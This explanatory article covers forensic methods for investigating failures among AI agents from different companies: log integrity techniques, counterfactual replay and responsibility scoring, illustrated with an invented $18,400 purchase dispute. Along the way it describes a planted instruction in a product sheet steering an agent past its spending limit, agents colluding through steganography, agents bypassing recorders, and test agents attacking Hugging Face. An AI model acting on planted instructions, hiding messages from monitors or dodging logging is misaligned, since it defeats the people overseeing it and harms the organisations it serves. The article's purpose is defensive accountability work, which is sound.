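Knowing who wrote a passage also does not reveal whose mistake caused a failure. Nian and colleagues removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed tasks and had a language model identify the agent at fault. The model was right in at most 4.2% of cases. Its accuracy rose to only 21.5% to 24.5% after their method restored the names. With the original names, it was between 35% and 54%, depending on the procedure.

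The method's main drawback for investigators is that operators have to set it up before the incident, because the signal can't be added to existing text. Each agent needs a key, the software that generates its text has to apply that key, and the auditor needs the register. An operator that buys access to a model may need the provider's cooperation, because the provider controls how the model's words are selected. Nian and colleagues assume that the agents are honest, and they did not test attempts to remove or forge the signal.

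In the invented purchase, the method would help more with a long report written by several agents than with the messages that matter most. An acceptance may be only a few words long, far shorter than the 64 tokens over which the auditor averages. If one of the supplier's employees typed the sentence about spending limits by hand, the sentence would have no watermark, and the method might attribute it to whichever agent wrote the surrounding text.

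## Detecting altered and missing records

In the invented purchase, the marketplace logged the buyer's limit notice as entry 4,117 and the supplier's acceptance as entry 4,119. These numbers establish which came first only if the marketplace kept the log honestly, and it might lose a commission if the order falls through. The other records are open to the same doubt because the parties under investigation wrote them.

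A log can mislead an investigator in four ways:

- Someone alters an entry later. The marketplace could swap the numbers of the notice and the acceptance.
- Someone omits an entry. The marketplace could leave the notice out.
- Someone writes a false entry at the time and signs it. The supplier could log an acceptance several seconds before its agent sent one.
- Someone keeps two versions of the log. The marketplace could show the buyer a log in which the notice came first and the supplier one in which the acceptance did.

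A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries, and it is complete if none are missing. Most techniques protect integrity. Sardianos and colleagues stress that proving a log's integrity never proves that it is complete.

### Entries altered later

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so step 151 of the buyer's log contains the hash of step 150. If someone changes step 150, its hash no longer matches the one stored in step 151. To hide the change, they would have to recompute the hash stored in every later entry, which a computer can do in a moment. A hash chain therefore exposes an operator's changes only if somebody else holds a recent hash from it, because changing any earlier entry would change that hash.

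*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) shows how to protect the existing entries of a log from an attacker who takes over the machine. The machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted computer. For each entry, it uses the current key to calculate a check value, hashes the key to get the next one, and deletes the old key. An intruder finds only the current key and can't reverse the hash to recover earlier keys, so they can't forge earlier entries. The trusted computer can recalculate every key from the first one and check the whole log.

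Schneier and Kelsey also point out that no such scheme can control what a machine logs after an attacker takes it over, or prevent anyone from deleting entries. Cryptography can only reveal the deletion, and only once the machine next contacts the trusted computer. They add that the problem disappears if the machine has a fast, reliable connection and can send off each entry at once. Agents that trade online usually have such a connection, so their operators can send each entry, or at least its hash, to an outside party.

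The scheme is also much weaker against a dishonest operator than against an intruder, because the operator can secretly keep the old keys. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a message in which Kelsey himself cautioned that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

To check a hash chain, an investigator has to recompute every entry since the last trusted hash. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. The log's keeper hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, the root, remains.

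Suppose a tree covers only entries 4,117 to 4,120. To prove that the acceptance (4,119) is in it, the marketplace supplies an inclusion proof, which consists of the hash of 4,120 and the joint hash of 4,117 and 4,118. The investigator hashes the acceptance, combines it with the first value, combines the result with the second, and compares the outcome with the root the marketplace published earlier. The proof grows by one hash when the number of entries doubles, so for 1,048,576 entries it needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

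A consistency proof shows that a log's earlier entries are unchanged and that new ones were only added after them. If the marketplace published one root at four entries and another at eight, it supplies the combined hash of the four new entries. The investigator hashes the old root together with this value and should get the new root. If the marketplace had changed or removed any of the first four entries, the result would not match. Logs of other sizes need a few more hashes, but the principle is the same. Neither proof reveals a record that was never added to the tree.

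### Missing entries

Sardianos and colleagues want recorders to number the entries on each channel separately. If number 58 follows number 56, an entry is missing, and the system can raise an alarm as soon as 58 arrives. But whoever assigns the numbers can drop a message before numbering it. The marketplace could leave the limit notice unrecorded and give number 4,117 to the next message, leaving no gap. The buyer would then need its own evidence that the notice had arrived.

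Signed receipts can provide that evidence. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, built a system for computers whose owners do not trust one another and tried it on file storage, email and video streaming. Each computer keeps a hash chain of the messages it sends and receives. In the invented purchase, PeerReview would handle the limit notice like this:

1. The buyer's system logs the notice and sends it with the number and hash of the log entry, both signed.
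2. The marketplace checks the signature, logs the notice together with the buyer's signed values, and returns the number and hash of its own entry, also signed.
3. The buyer keeps the marketplace's signed values as a receipt.

The receipt commits the marketplace to entry 4,117 and to everything before it. If the marketplace later presents a log without the notice, the receipt proves the log is false. The marketplace can't invent a notice either, because it would need the buyer's signature.

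The marketplace might never acknowledge the notice. Haeberlen and colleagues point out that others cannot distinguish a refusal from a slow network. PeerReview therefore classes a silent computer as "suspected" and uses "exposed" only when there is proof of misconduct. The buyer can pass its notice to "witnesses", other computers assigned to check on the marketplace, which deliver it again. The suspicion ends when the marketplace acknowledges the notice. An investigator can likewise treat a missing receipt as grounds for suspicion, but not as proof of misconduct.

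Signing and checking receipts added about 1.5 milliseconds per request on 2007 hardware, which hardly matters in a negotiation that lasts days. Witnesses add more overhead because they fetch and check other computers' logs. With five witnesses per computer, average traffic in the email test rose from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second.

### Two versions of one log

Haeberlen and colleagues illustrate this problem with a server that has ten units of storage to allocate. It grants eight to one client and five to another. An honest server could have given either answer, and the server can keep a separate, flawless log for each client, so the clients can detect the fraud only by comparing what they were told.

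In PeerReview, participants forward the receipts they collect to the server's witnesses. A witness takes the receipts with the lowest and highest numbers and asks the server for all the log entries between them. These entries must form one chain that contains the hash from every receipt. A server that keeps two logs cannot produce such a chain, and its signatures on the receipts are evidence of the misconduct.

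Public append-only logs are another way to make everyone see the same version. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which logs the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Its logs are Merkle trees that anyone can inspect, so a website's owner can spot a certificate that someone else obtained in the website's name. The commitments that Sardianos and colleagues want operators to publish would also be Merkle roots, released continuously. A public log's operator can be dishonest too, so users still need to compare the roots they have seen.

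### Entries that were false from the start

Hashes and receipts prove what a party recorded, but not that the record is true. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Its log would pass every check, and only another station nearby or a satellite image could expose the error. Schneier and Kelsey warn that an intruder might log a fake attack hours after the real one, which would mislead an investigator about when the break-in happened.

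Sardianos and colleagues would limit the opportunities for this by keeping recorders' signing keys in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that shields programs and keys from the rest of the machine. The environment can sign a statement about which program it is running. An investigator can compare this statement with the published version of the recorder to check that the operator has not modified the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues mention two remaining risks, a compromised signing key and attacks through side channels outside the protected area.

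Even an unmodified recorder can receive false input. The supplier could set its server's clock back, or feed the recorder an acceptance that its agent never wrote, and the resulting entry would still carry a valid signature. An investigator can discover the falsehood only by comparing the entry with a record the supplier does not control, such as the marketplace's receipt.

### Agent Flight Recorder

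The prototype that Bindschaedler and colleagues built combines several of these techniques. It groups entries into batches called epochs, builds a Merkle tree for each epoch, and links the epochs in a chain:

R<sub>t</sub> = H(M<sub>t</sub> ‖ R<sub>t−1</sub>)

M<sub>t</sub> is the root of the tree for epoch t, R<sub>t−1</sub> is the result for the previous epoch, ‖ joins the two values, and H is the hash function. If someone deletes a whole epoch, the next epoch's result no longer matches the hash recomputed from the remaining records.

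The recorder then writes R<sub>t</sub> to a public blockchain, a step called anchoring. A public blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain and no single company can easily rewrite. The entries themselves stay with the operator.

To test the design, Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 entries at ten positions, including the last two.

| Tampering | Plain log | With hash chain | With Merkle trees as well | With anchoring as well |
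|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapped entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed changes to the final entry because no later entry contained its hash. There were no false alarms. The perfect scores for Merkle trees without anchoring warrant some caution, since an attacker who controls the machine could rebuild the tree unless someone outside the machine had the old root. Bindschaedler and colleagues also acknowledge that an investigator needs a copy stored elsewhere to detect that someone has cut off the end of a log.

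The typical delay per entry is tiny, but the entry that closes an epoch takes longer. With 100 entries per epoch, that entry took about 30 milliseconds, mostly because the software had to prepare and sign a blockchain transaction. An operator could do this in the background.

Entries remain vulnerable until the recorder anchors their epoch. At one entry per second, this takes up to 100 seconds with epochs of 100 entries and up to ten seconds with epochs of ten. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 entries in epochs of 100 costs $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Epochs of ten would raise the cost on the low-cost network to $22.95. The researchers measured the computation on a test network but assumed the prices.

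When one organisation's agent delegates a task to another's, the design also covers disputes over whether the resulting action was authorised. A hash in the second agent's entry links it to the first agent's request. An investigator uses the entry and its inclusion proof to recalculate the epoch's value, then compares it with the one on the blockchain. If an organisation has anchored two conflicting versions of an epoch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

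In a simulated dispute of this kind, even the plain log contained the answer. Anchoring also let a neutral party verify the record without trusting either organisation's key or server.

Bindschaedler and colleagues present this as an advantage for organisations that have not agreed on a trusted intermediary. These organisations still need some agreement, because each has to announce which blockchain account is its own, and someone has to hand over the entries and proofs. If an operator withholds or loses them, the blockchain shows that a log existed but not what was in it. An operator can also delay anchoring, and nobody will notice unless someone is watching.

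Companies that already trade under a marketplace's terms may find it simpler to use a public log or a timestamping service named in those terms. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that these options may be better where the parties have agreed on an auditor in advance, and they did not test either one against the blockchain.

### Progress towards a common standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a working group on signed transparency records. The group's basic design became a proposed standard in June 2026 as *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). In this design, a single issuer registers a signed statement with a transparency service and gets a receipt that others can verify. An operator could register the root of an agent's log this way.

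The parts that let different companies' software work together are less settled. According to *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, the IETF page that tracks the working group's documents, the common interface for such services was with the editors who prepare standards for publication by late November 2026. The IETF's steering group was due to consider one receipt format on 17 December, and the working group had just published its first draft of another.

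The same page lists 39 related documents, and 15 of them mention agents in their titles. This reflects a lot of interest but little agreement. Most are proposals by individuals that the IETF has not endorsed, and one of the 15 is a notice that its proposer has given up. IETF drafts expire after six months unless someone updates them.

Several of the proposals start from the problem that operators' records about themselves are weak evidence. Emirdag (2026), in *SCITT AI Agent Execution*, proposes that an independent party hold the evidence, because an operator can change logs it controls. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, argue that an agent's record of itself can be useful but cannot on its own prove anything to a third party. In their example, a user asks for a cheap flight but gets a non-refundable business-class ticket after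 three agents handle the booking, one each for the user, a booking agency and an airline.

Kühlewind and Birkholz use distributed logging, in which each party records its own behaviour. A store separate from the agent holds the records, and a transparency log can issue receipts for them. Alternatively, the agents can send their records to each other's stores over their existing connection. This adds less overhead but requires more trust, because each store then belongs to one of the parties.

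*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format with a hash chain but makes signatures optional. An unsigned log in this format would be weak evidence in the hypothetical purchase, because the marketplace could renumber the entries, recompute the chain and present a log that passed every check.

### Whether the marketplace renumbered its entries

Suppose the marketplace returned a signed receipt for each message, as in PeerReview. The buyer's receipt contains the entry number 4,117 and a hash that covers all entries up to that point. The investigator asks the marketplace for those entries and recalculates the hash. If it matches the one in the receipt and the acceptance is not among the entries, the marketplace can't have logged the acceptance before entry 4,117 and renumbered it later.

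The investigator can also check the log against the supplier's receipt, which is numbered 4,119. Starting from the hash in the buyer's receipt, the investigator adds entries 4,118 and 4,119 and should arrive at the hash in the supplier's receipt. If the marketplace cannot supply entries that produce this result, it showed the two companies different logs. This check may not be possible, because the sequence favours the buyer and the supplier therefore has little reason to hand over its receipt.

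Anchoring alone would be weaker evidence here. The notice and the acceptance are only two entries apart, so they probably belong to the same epoch, and the marketplace could have swapped them before anchoring either one. An immediate receipt for the notice makes such a swap detectable.

The receipt protects the buyer if the marketplace colludes with the supplier after issuing it, but not if they collude before. The marketplace could hold the notice back for a second, alert the supplier, and log the supplier's hurried acceptance as entry 4,117 and the notice as entry 4,118. All its signatures and hashes would be correct. The buyer would notice only a slight delay in getting its receipt, which a slow network could also explain.

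| Question | Evidence if the marketplace acted alone | Evidence if it colluded with the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Did the marketplace renumber entries after it sent the buyer's receipt? | The buyer's receipt | The buyer's receipt |
| Did it log the notice and the acceptance in the order they arrived? | The supplier's record of when it sent the acceptance | None in either company's log that the buyer can trust |
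| Did the product sheet contain the sentence about limits? | The supplier's original and the buyer's copy | The buyer's copy, but only if the supplier or the marketplace signed it on delivery |

PeerReview has the same limitation. Haeberlen and colleagues describe a client that breaks the rules by requesting more storage before it releases what it has. If the server conceals this, a third computer receives only correct replies from the server and cannot expose the client. They consider such faults of little practical relevance, because the colluding computers appear to behave correctly towards everyone else. That may be true of a shared file system, but such a fault would matter to a buyer who has to pay $18,400 because of a sequence it couldn't check.

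Sardianos and colleagues hold that nobody can defeat a colluding recorder within a single organisation's systems. An investigator can only hope to find a contradiction with records held elsewhere. The buyer could create such a record by registering the hash of its notice with an independent log when it sends the notice to the marketplace. That would prove the notice existed by a certain time, but not that the marketplace received it. The marketplace's terms could also make a lower limit binding as soon as the log registers the notice's hash, so that the supplier would gain nothing from the notice being held back.

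### Actions that nobody records

None of these safeguards applies to a message that never reaches a recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Their recorder can reveal that a whole epoch is missing, but an action that bypasses it leaves no visible gap in the log. For instance, an agent that can run its own commands might order directly from the supplier's website instead of through the marketplace's ordering tool. The operator can make this harder by keeping the purchasing credentials in a recorded gateway, so that the agent must go through it to buy anything. If that gateway runs in protected hardware, outsiders can also check that the operator has not replaced it with a version that skips entries.

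Agents can also hide their meaning in messages sent through recorded channels. Sardianos and colleagues cite research by Motwani and colleagues (2024) on agents that collude through steganography, which means hiding messages in ordinary text. For example, two suppliers' agents might signal their lowest price through their choice of greeting. The recorder would capture every word and both companies' hashes would match, but an investigator would see only ordinary greetings.

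Unrecorded actions often leave traces in other parties' records. An order placed outside the marketplace still leads to an invoice, a payment and a delivery. If the supplier can show an order that the buyer signed but the buyer's log doesn't contain, the investigator knows that the agent used another channel or that someone removed the entry. Sardianos and colleagues want operators to publish a signed list of channels before deployment, which would help the investigator distinguish between the two.

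A private warning may leave no such mismatch. If a marketplace employee had phoned the supplier while the notice was waiting, the call would have affected only the timing of an acceptance that looked normal in every log. An investigator would need phone records or a witness to discover the call.

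## Working out the cause from the joined record

Suppose the investigator of the invented purchase has joined the logs, matched every receipt and found nothing altered or missing. The timeline shows that the buyer's agent opened the product sheet, which included a sentence about spending limits, and later ordered hardware for $18,400. But the agent might have placed the same order if the sheet had not included that sentence, and the timeline would look almost identical.

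Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished transcript alone. One reason is that suspicious steps also occur in runs that end well. They cite a study of multi-agent systems that found faulty checking of results was common even in successful runs. Similarly, the buyer's agent checked its limit only once, but it may have done the same in hundreds of purchases that caused no trouble.

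The choice of cases can also create a false pattern. Pakhomov and Nijkamp studied how planted instructions reached agents in ActBench, a collection of 24,000 runs for testing agents' safety. The instructions arrived in a response from an online service in 84.9% of the successful attacks and 84.6% of the labelled tasks, so the high share among successful attacks largely reflected the mix of tasks. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for services as for local files, with an uncertainty range of 0.63 to 2.02. The data therefore could not show that either route was more dangerous.

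Pakhomov and Nijkamp want experiments to support claims about cause. Each experiment would resume the same agent from the same saved moment and change only the part of its history suspected of being the cause. These experiments are slow, so software that could first pick out the likely agent and step would help.

### How well automated methods find the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the benchmark that most later work starts from. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts marked the agent most responsible for each failure and the step with the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They spent about 84 hours in total and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

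Zhang and colleagues then had language models read the logs. At best, the models named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. On runs of Magentic-One, a mature, hand-designed team of agents, no method found the right step in more than 8.77% of cases. The models tested, such as OpenAI's o1, are now old.

More recent results are better at finding the step, but still weak. In *DeFA* (2026), three models read the same 184 logs one step at a time. They named the right agent in 41.3% to 46.7% of cases and the right step in 22.3% to 27.2%. In about 60% of cases, they came within three steps of the right one. This method was a baseline for comparison, so newer methods may do better. A near miss can be good enough for a developer, who will read the surrounding entries anyway, but in a dispute, being three steps off can mean blaming the buyer's agent instead of the supplier's.

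Who&When Pro is a larger successor with 12,326 failed runs. Its creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept only those that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). The labels are therefore based on the inserted errors rather than an expert's opinion. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes the task as "nearly saturated" for single-agent runs and leaves them out, which suggests that models do very well on them. Runs with several agents remain harder.

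No single score is the best for 2026, partly because researchers use different parts of Who&When Pro. *CoEvo-RSI* uses 1,750 multi-agent runs, while *ReCast* tests on 1,251 runs and *DeFA* on 300. High scores can also mislead. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in Who&When Pro that can help a model guess the answer without comparing the steps. An error that researchers insert may stand out from the surrounding text more than an agent's own mistake would.

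Some tests may instead understate what models can do. The dataset in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) includes everything each agent saw at each step, but *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) removes this to make the logs resemble those in Who&When. An investigator with the complete inputs might get better answers.

Even people find long runs difficult. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people looked for the critical error in each of 486 failed runs. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, their agreement was 0.91 for runs that averaged 29 steps but only 0.67 for coding runs that averaged 120. The run in the invented purchase was longer than either average, with the order placed at step 212.

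A more basic problem is that these benchmarks require every failure to be attributed to an agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 25 runs of Magentic-One in which a model provider's content filter returned an error and the experiment's own script then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In all 25, the official label still listed an agent as the cause. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) excluded 12 of 100 failed runs from its test because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. Du and Chen (2026), who propose a system called *Audita* for recording and analysing incidents, report the same bias in models that act as judges, which always named someone as responsible, even for genuine accidents.

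Investigators should therefore include the harness, the tools and the model provider among the possible causes. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also allows for several steps contributing to one failure, which fits the invented purchase better than a search for a single cause. For now, a model's reading of the log seems useful mainly for deciding what to test by replay.

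### How counterfactual replay works

To test whether the supplier's sentence made a difference, the investigator would proceed as follows:

1. Restore the saved state from just before the agent opened the product sheet, with the original model version and settings.
2. Run the agent without any change, to check that the replay resembles what happened.
3. Remove the sentence from the sheet, leave everything else as it was, and run the agent again.
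4. Repeat both versions many times and compare how often the agent places the order.

During these runs, the harness answers each tool call with the saved response, a technique called stubbing, so the agent cannot buy more hardware.

Stubbing works only as long as the agent does roughly what it did before. Without the sentence, the buyer's agent might ask the supplier a question it didn't ask in the original negotiation, and there would be no saved answer. The investigator can make up a plausible reply, which adds a guess to the experiment, or ask the supplier to run its own agent, which requires the cooperation of a party under suspicion.

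The replay's starting point also affects the result. Suppose the investigator starts at step 212 and deletes the sentence from the model's input, but leaves working notes in which the agent had already written that limits no longer apply. The agent would probably order again, and the sentence would look harmless. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that changing only what the agent sees measures a direct effect. To measure the total effect, the investigator has to start before the agent read the sheet or also undo what followed from reading it.

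The edited version must also keep the source of every other passage unchanged. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers took a false claim from a model's own reasoning and presented the same words as coming from a user, a tool or the model's memory. The models then explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often. Replaying the supplier's messages as the agent's own notes could therefore change the outcome by itself.

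The investigator needs many runs because a model can respond differently to the same input. Suppose the agent orders in nine of ten runs with the sentence and in six of ten without it. The difference is 30 percentage points, but the 95% margin of error for so few runs is about 36 points, so the sentence may have had no effect. If the agent orders in 96 of 100 runs with the sentence and in 62 of 100 without it, the difference is 34 points, with a margin of error of about 10. In that case, the sentence made the order more likely, but the agent would probably have placed it anyway.

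### Tests of Causal Agent Replay

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents open-source software that replays a run from each step in turn. It keeps the earlier actions as recorded, has the model choose again at that step, and lets the run continue many times. If the harm becomes much rarer, the choice at that step may have been important.

When this method has the model choose again at an early step, the model also chooses again at every later one, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore looks for the "point of commitment", the latest step at which a new choice still makes a measurable difference. In one demonstration, instructions hidden in a customer's message lead a support agent to issue a refund. The software identifies the step where the agent decided on the refund, which came before the step that issued it.

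Shah tested the software on small artificial models with causes he had built in. In a three-step model whose outcome depended on the middle step, the software picked that step. Another model produced the harm only if two steps both went wrong. Correcting either step would have prevented the harm, so testing one step at a time attributed nearly the whole effect to each and exaggerated the total.

For such cases, Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. It averages what each step adds across every order in which the steps could join the run. The software estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for an irrelevant third. The total was 0.909, close to the exact answer of 0.91.

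These results show that the calculations work when the answer is known, but not that they work on real incidents. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that the two artificial models are the only validation and that Shah reports no figure for how often replays reproduce the recorded actions. Shah's demonstrations also use simulated tools, so they leave out the difficulties of a real marketplace.

The choice of rule can change who gets blamed. Who&When marks the earliest decisive mistake, while Shah looks for the latest step that could still have changed the outcome. In the invented purchase, the earliest mistake might be the step where the agent copied the supplier's sentence into its notes, which draws attention to the supplier. The latest step might be the order itself, which draws attention to the buyer's missing limit check. A report should therefore state which rule the investigator used.

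### When a replay does not match the original

An exact replay is often impossible if the model runs on a provider's servers. Shah notes that even with the temperature at zero, the model can give different answers because the number of requests a server processes together affects how the arithmetic is rounded. Some recent models do not let users set the temperature. Du and Chen expect exact replays only when the investigator has the model's weights, fixes the seeds and tools, and does one run at a time on an otherwise idle server. For other models, they would report a statistical result and a score for how closely the replays followed the recorded actions.

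A saved state can also be incomplete without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a fixed script in place of a model and a tool that failed at random. They saved 24 states, restored five copies of each, and started every copy with the same seed as the original run. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run for nine of the 24 states when the tool failed 5% of the time, and for 20 when it failed 20% of the time.

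The saved state did not include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that position too, every copy matched the original run. The final score was the same in all versions, so comparing outcomes would not have revealed the problem. An investigator should therefore compare an unedited replay with the original log step by step before removing anything, because replays can agree with each other without matching the original.

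A change of model is harder to handle. If the provider has updated the model under the same name, the replay shows how the new version behaves. If the provider has withdrawn the model, the investigator cannot run it. A successor might ignore planted instructions that the original followed, so the supplier's sentence would look harmless. Sardianos and colleagues recommend making no causal claim if unannounced changes make the effect impossible to estimate. They say the largest gap in their design is the question of when a replay is valid.

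### Harm spread over interchangeable agents

Even with a perfect replay, investigators can fail to find a cause if one agent steps in for another. Sardianos and colleagues use the term "attribution laundering" for spreading a harmful act over interchangeable agents so that removing any one of them would not prevent the harm. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) describes a similar "responsibility gap", in which a group causes harm but no single member could have averted it. In its example of three factories that harm fish, it is probably hardest to hold any one factory responsible when all three decide at the same time.

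To detect such cases, Sardianos and colleagues first measure the effect of suppressing an agent, which means skipping its actions while the other agents remain free to react:

v(X) = P(harm) − P(harm with X suppressed)

An effect of 1 means that the harm always occurs in unedited replays and never occurs without X. An effect of 0 means that suppressing X makes no difference. The investigator can also suppress several agents at once. The "synergy residual" compares the effect of suppressing all the agents together with the effects of suppressing them one at a time:

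ρ = (v(all agents) − the sum of each agent's v) / v(all agents)

If ρ is close to 1, the harm came from the combination of agents, and no single agent was decisive. If ρ is zero or negative, at least some agents could have prevented the harm individually. The formula does not apply if suppressing all the agents does not reduce the harm.

In the invented purchase, let the harm be that the buyer becomes bound to the $18,400 order. The replay starts just before step 212, when the marketplace already holds the buyer's full shopping cart. If the buyer's agent stops there, the marketplace's agent usually treats the cart as a stalled order and submits it. The order takes effect in every unedited replay, and the other replays give these invented results:

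| Suppressed agents | Replays in which the order still takes effect | v |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's agent | 90% | 0.10 |
| Marketplace's resubmitting agent | 95% | 0.05 |
| Both of these | 0% | 1.00 |
| Supplier's agent | 0% | 1.00 |
| All three | 0% | 1.00 |

For the buyer's and the marketplace's agents, the residual is (1.00 − 0.10 − 0.05) / 1.00 = 0.85. Either agent can get the order through without the other, so testing them one at a time makes both look almost irrelevant.

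The result changes if the investigator also counts the supplier's agent. No order exists unless that agent accepts, so its individual effect is 1.00, and the residual becomes (1.00 − 0.10 − 0.05 − 1.00) / 1.00 = −0.15. The buyer's and the marketplace's agents are as interchangeable as before, but the residual no longer shows this because the individual effect of the supplier's agent is so large.

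Both calculations are correct. The residual for two agents shows that the buyer and the marketplace had two ways of submitting the order, and the residual for three shows that at least one agent could have stopped the order alone. Neither shows that the supplier's agent did anything wrong, because every sale needs a seller's acceptance.

The choice of agents also affects how much responsibility each one gets. Sardianos and colleagues divide the total effect by Shapley value, following *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). With the numbers above, the shares are:

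| Agents counted | Residual | Buyer's agent | Marketplace's agent | Supplier's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's and marketplace's | 0.85 | 0.525 | 0.475 | Not counted |
| All three | −0.15 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

The marketplace would prefer the second row and the supplier the first. The investigator should therefore decide which agents to count before seeing any results, for instance every agent that could submit, change or accept the order. Publishing each agent's individual effect and the residual for smaller groups also helps readers see that two of the three agents in the group are interchangeable.

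Another weakness of Shapley values is that they average over many imagined situations, while an investigation concerns one that happened. *FunnelAudit* (2026) compared such averages with exact responsibility in recommender systems, which choose the items a user sees. The component with the highest Shapley score was responsible in at least 96% of incidents where the system included an item, but in only 25% to 61% of incidents where the system left one out.

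Sardianos and colleagues hold some events at their recorded values during the replay to examine what happened in the actual case. Suppose the log shows that the marketplace's agent never touched this order. The investigator keeps that agent inactive in every replay and compares replays with and without the buyer's agent. The order takes effect in 95% of the replays with the buyer's agent and in none without it, an effect of 0.95. This shows that the buyer's agent was a cause, even though its effect was only 0.10 when the marketplace's agent could step in.

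The investigator may have to try many combinations of fixed events and usually has to stop at some maximum number. If no cause turns up by then, the investigator can report only how far the search went. Sardianos and colleagues insist that such a result does not exonerate anyone.

Du and Chen also grade responsibility. If two commands would each have been enough to cause the harm, each gets a grade of one half. The classical formula behind such grades counts the events that an investigator changes from what happened. Sardianos and colleagues reject it for their own design because their replays hold those events fixed, while Du and Chen argue that a suitable conversion preserves the formula. Two investigators with the same evidence could therefore report different grades.

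An attacker can also make an innocent agent look like a cause. Du and Chen describe an insider who waits for another agent's ordinary message and issues a harmful command only if that message arrives. Removing the message prevents the harm, so an honest replay gives the sender the maximum grade. They therefore call an agent culpable only if it also broke a rule that applied to it.

A high residual does not prove a scheme either. Companies often run interchangeable agents so that their services keep working when one fails, and the marketplace's agent exists to complete stalled orders. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that they have not calibrated the residual and that nobody has studied how it behaves when some agents are interchangeable and others are individually necessary, as in the invented purchase with three agents.

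### What each level of evidence permits

Sardianos and colleagues divide their rising requirements for evidence into four tiers. The examples below use the invented purchase.

| Tier | Required evidence | Permitted claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | An account based on the order of events | A hypothesis to investigate | The product sheet may have influenced the order |
| E1 | A protected log from one recorder, with proof that no entry on its channels is altered or missing | A description of what was recorded, and advice on repairs | The agent checked its limit once and should check again before ordering |
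| E2 | E1 plus a counterfactual test with its margin of error and the extent of the search | A claim about cause | The sentence made the order about 34 percentage points more likely |
| E3 | E2 plus confirmation by independent recorders in separately controlled systems | A claim that names a principal | The supplier's sheet contributed to the unauthorised order |

The tiers an investigation can reach depend on what the organisations set up before the incident, and later work cannot make up for missing preparation. Without protected recording, every finding stays at E0. If an operator has listed its recorded channels, saved what is needed for a replay and declared its thresholds in advance, its investigators can reach E2. E3 also requires a standing agreement between separately controlled organisations.

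In the invented purchase, the buyer could reach E2 but not E3 with its own log and a valid replay. If the model provider has since replaced the model and the effect can no longer be estimated, the finding drops to E1, and the buyer cannot claim that the sentence caused anything.

The tiers are a sensible restraint on accusations, but they are part of an untested design, which Sardianos and colleagues describe as "an architecture, not a system". An investigator could use the tiers now to label findings, without building the rest of the design.

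### Formal measures and human judgement

Even a reliable responsibility score might not match what people consider fair. *Responsibility in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making* (Saxena, Triantafyllou and Radanović, 2026) compared several formal measures with the judgements of participants in a large survey. The participants assessed agents in a modified version of Goofspiel, the card game used in the earlier simulations of responsibility. No measure consistently matched their answers. The participants were biased for or against particular agents, and their judgements depended on how much information the agents had when deciding.

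In the invented purchase, the buyer's agent did not know that an employee was about to lower the limit, so people might assign it less blame than a formula that considers only whether the order would have happened without the agent. But people may also be biased towards one agent, which would be a poor reason for its operator to pay less. A formula at least applies the same rule to every party.

Sardianos and colleagues conclude from the survey that their system should report the evidence and the measures but not a verdict. Du and Chen also intend their results to inform human and legal judgement. They report separately which duties applied, who breached them, whether the breach made a difference and what harm followed. For example, the supplier may have broken the marketplace's rules by putting an instruction for agents in its product sheet, even if the replays show that the buyer's agent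 would have placed the order without it.

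## Cross-company investigations in 2026

Most of the techniques described so far are proposals. In 2026, companies had to investigate real incidents with whatever records their systems kept. In the best-documented case, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July. On 26 August, OpenAI and a team of outside investigators each published a report.

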